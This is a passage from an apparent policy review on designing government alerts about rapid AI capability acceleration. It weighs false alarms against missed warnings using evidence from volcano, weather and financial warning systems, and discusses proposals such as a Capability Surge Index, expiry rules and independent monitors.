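Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, comes closer to the problem by borrowing from the bank regulation that followed the 2008 financial crisis, under which banks may have to hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast. Mehta proposes stricter controls on AI companies when capabilities across the industry rise quickly, and looser ones when the rise slows. The signal would be a "Capability Surge Index", based mainly on how quickly the leading companies' models rise on a measure that multiplies the computing power used to train a model by how independently it can act and how many systems it can reach.

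Mehta acknowledges that the index cannot distinguish a real acceleration from companies racing each other or spreading the same ideas, so some of the surges it flagged would presumably be false alarms. He would leave the final decision to regulators, who would have to respond to the index in public and give their reasons. He lists seven ways the system could fail, including lobbying by companies, abuse by the state and manipulation of the measurements, but not lost credibility after a false alarm. The system exists only on paper, but he proposes testing it in exercises that measure, among other things, how long officials take to sort incoming reports. Such exercises could also show how much the early rungs help the later ones, which the sensitivity check has to assume.

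Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, worry about the opposite error, missing real incidents. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten incidents. They found that five met the standard for escalation and two called for an alert, and they discarded the other three. They conclude that current laws miss incidents because of how the laws are designed. Under California's SB 53, for example, the theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage, by which time it may be too late to contain the theft.

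They also describe a problem that resembles alarm fatigue. Some harms are continuous, such as the psychological effects of chatbots on a small share of a huge number of users. A rule that triggers whenever such harm is present would always be on, making escalation meaningless, while a rule that never triggers would miss the harm. They suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and escalate only when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI acceleration is also continuous, so a trigger such as "AI does a large share of the research" would soon be permanently met. A trigger based on an unusual change in the rate could switch off again.

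Forum writers have debated the fable more directly than the papers have. In *Should we cry "wolf"?*, one comment argues that false alarms do the most harm to the people who raise them, who become less able to coordinate and describe reality to each other. Another says that the fable misleads more than it helps, and that people should propose a specific action and analyse its likely effects. This advice is easier to apply to an escalation ladder, because people can debate whether a 30-day reporting rule is worthwhile without first agreeing on whether the danger is real.

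### Which design measures have evidence behind them?

No one seems to have tested any design measure on an AI alert. In this table, "moderate" means controlled experiments mostly agree, "weak" means the evidence is mixed or indirect, and "untested" means there are only arguments or theoretical models.

| Measure | Best available evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| State the probability | Laboratory and online experiments on weather and financial decisions | Moderate |
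| Fix beforehand what counts as false | None on trust | Untested |
| Publish reviews | Experiments with conflicting results | Weak |
| Set expiry dates and step-down rules | Experiments on revised forecasts, and surveys after Japan's advisory | Weak |
| Separate the monitor from interested parties | Theoretical models | Untested |

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a way to base the trigger for an alert on probability. Most companies' thresholds describe what a model can do, whereas a risk threshold sets a limit on the risk. For instance, it might require that the chance of criminals using AI to cause a certain amount of economic damage not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. An alert under such a rule would have to include a number, unlike OpenAI's "cannot rule out". The experiments are a reason to expect that the number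 would help, but forecasters of AI acceleration have no past cases to check their numbers against, so an unsupported figure such as 20% could do more harm than an honest range.

Ardid and colleagues suggest presenting volcano alerts as levels of raised risk, as fire services do when they rate wildfire danger. A "high" rating means that hikers should be careful, not that a fire is expected. This approach might suit AI alerts too, but Ardid and colleagues did not test it, and the American colour-coded terrorism alerts also showed levels of risk but hardly ever changed.

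A government could say in advance what result would make its alert false, who would measure it, and by what date. METR's audit of Anthropic shows why this is difficult. METR's best estimate was that the pace of progress had doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. A government might announce that a later audit finding of 2 or more would confirm its alert, a finding below 1.5 would make it false, and anything in between would leave it undecided. Many honest results would fall in between, but opponents would find it harder to substitute a test of their own.

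There is reason to doubt that the public would notice a precise definition, since the National Weather Service has one for false tornado warnings and residents still use their own. Legislators and company lawyers are more likely to read the definition, and they are the most important audience at the early rungs. Choosing the threshold is harder. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. Ord usefully suggests that the reports also include how long a company takes to complete one round of improving its models. He thinks that how far this time can shrink is central to whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

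**Published reviews.** Explaining a cancelled threat did not restore credibility in Breznitz's laboratory, but explaining the method in advance reduced the harm from later errors in one of Bolton and Katok's experiments. Officials should therefore probably publish how they will decide before they issue an alert, and afterwards publish the evidence they had when they acted. Companies' trade secrets will limit what officials can publish, as they did when Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from METR's public report. Reviews should also cover periods without alerts and look for threats that officials missed, because otherwise a government could avoid review by never issuing an alert.

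**Expiry dates and step-down rules.** Mehta expects controls that visibly relax in calm periods to survive changes of government better than controls that only tighten. This is a reasonable guess, but he doesn't test it. In the snow experiments, people lost less trust when forecasters changed a forecast than when the forecast was wrong, though those changes came before anyone knew the outcome. Japan's experience suggests an end date need not make people careless, since hardly anyone who heard that the Nankai advisory had ended thought they could stop preparing.

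Like the volcano alerts that Ardid and colleagues tested, an AI alert could stay in force through a brief dip, ending only after, say, two quarterly reports in a row were below the threshold. Mehta's other proposal, a sunset clause, is riskier. It would limit abuse by ending the regulator's powers unless legislators renewed them. But the vote could come just after a false alarm, when opponents were strongest, and the government could lose the powers because of one quiet year.

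**An independent monitor.** Mehta would have groups of experts handle each company's reports independently of that company. Lab staff would rotate through these groups, under rules that kept them out of cases involving their employer. Including them is a compromise, because many of the people who understand AI research best work for the companies. The 22 people who signed the September paper include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A critic can call their warning self-interested, but a panel without such people might miss an acceleration that insiders would have recognised.

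A government monitor is not neutral either. Mehta warns that officials could use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities or punish firms that have fallen out of favour. He proposes legal limits on how officials use the data, an oversight board and a right to challenge decisions in court.

Better evidence could reduce the need to trust anyone's motives. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks how researchers could run safe, controlled demonstrations of a danger that would convince decision-makers. The clock tests that engineers ran before 2000 were demonstrations of this kind. A demonstration that AI can carry out a round of AI research without human help would be harder to dismiss as a sales pitch if a sceptical government could repeat it. Together with the model of rival labs, this suggests that letting others check the evidence may protect credibility more than changing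 who issues the alert.

### The cost of silence

A government can avoid false alarms by waiting to warn, but missed events also lower trust in those who issue warnings. Ardid and colleagues write that the failures to warn before the eruptions at Ontake and Whakaari brought lasting criticism. The evidence is mixed, though, because people in the British seasonal forecast experiment offered more for protection after a run of missed events. A disaster without a warning can evidently make people more willing to protect themselves while lowering their opinion of the agency that failed to warn them.

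Waiting can also seem like the right choice for a long time. Ardid and colleagues examined Ruapehu, a New Zealand volcano with ski fields on its slopes, which had only two minor eruptions and no casualties in the years they studied. Over that period, precautions based on forecasts would have cost more than doing nothing. They attribute this to lucky timing, because either eruption could have come on a day when the slopes were full. Their case for accepting many false alarms holds only over long periods, and a government with an election in two years may not be in office that long.

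Judging by the incidents that Gomez and colleagues tested, current AI rules already tend not to require reports. Companies can miss things too, as when Anthropic failed to notice an acceleration in time. If a government avoided requiring reports for fear of crying wolf, it would have to rely on those companies to tell it when to act.

Saving credibility for a later warning makes sense only if that warning can still do some good. Chan and colleagues estimate that, if *r* stayed at its central values after AI had taken over all AI research and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Their estimate could easily be wrong, but if it is roughly right, a legislature that took a year to agree on its first rung would use up two-thirds of that time.
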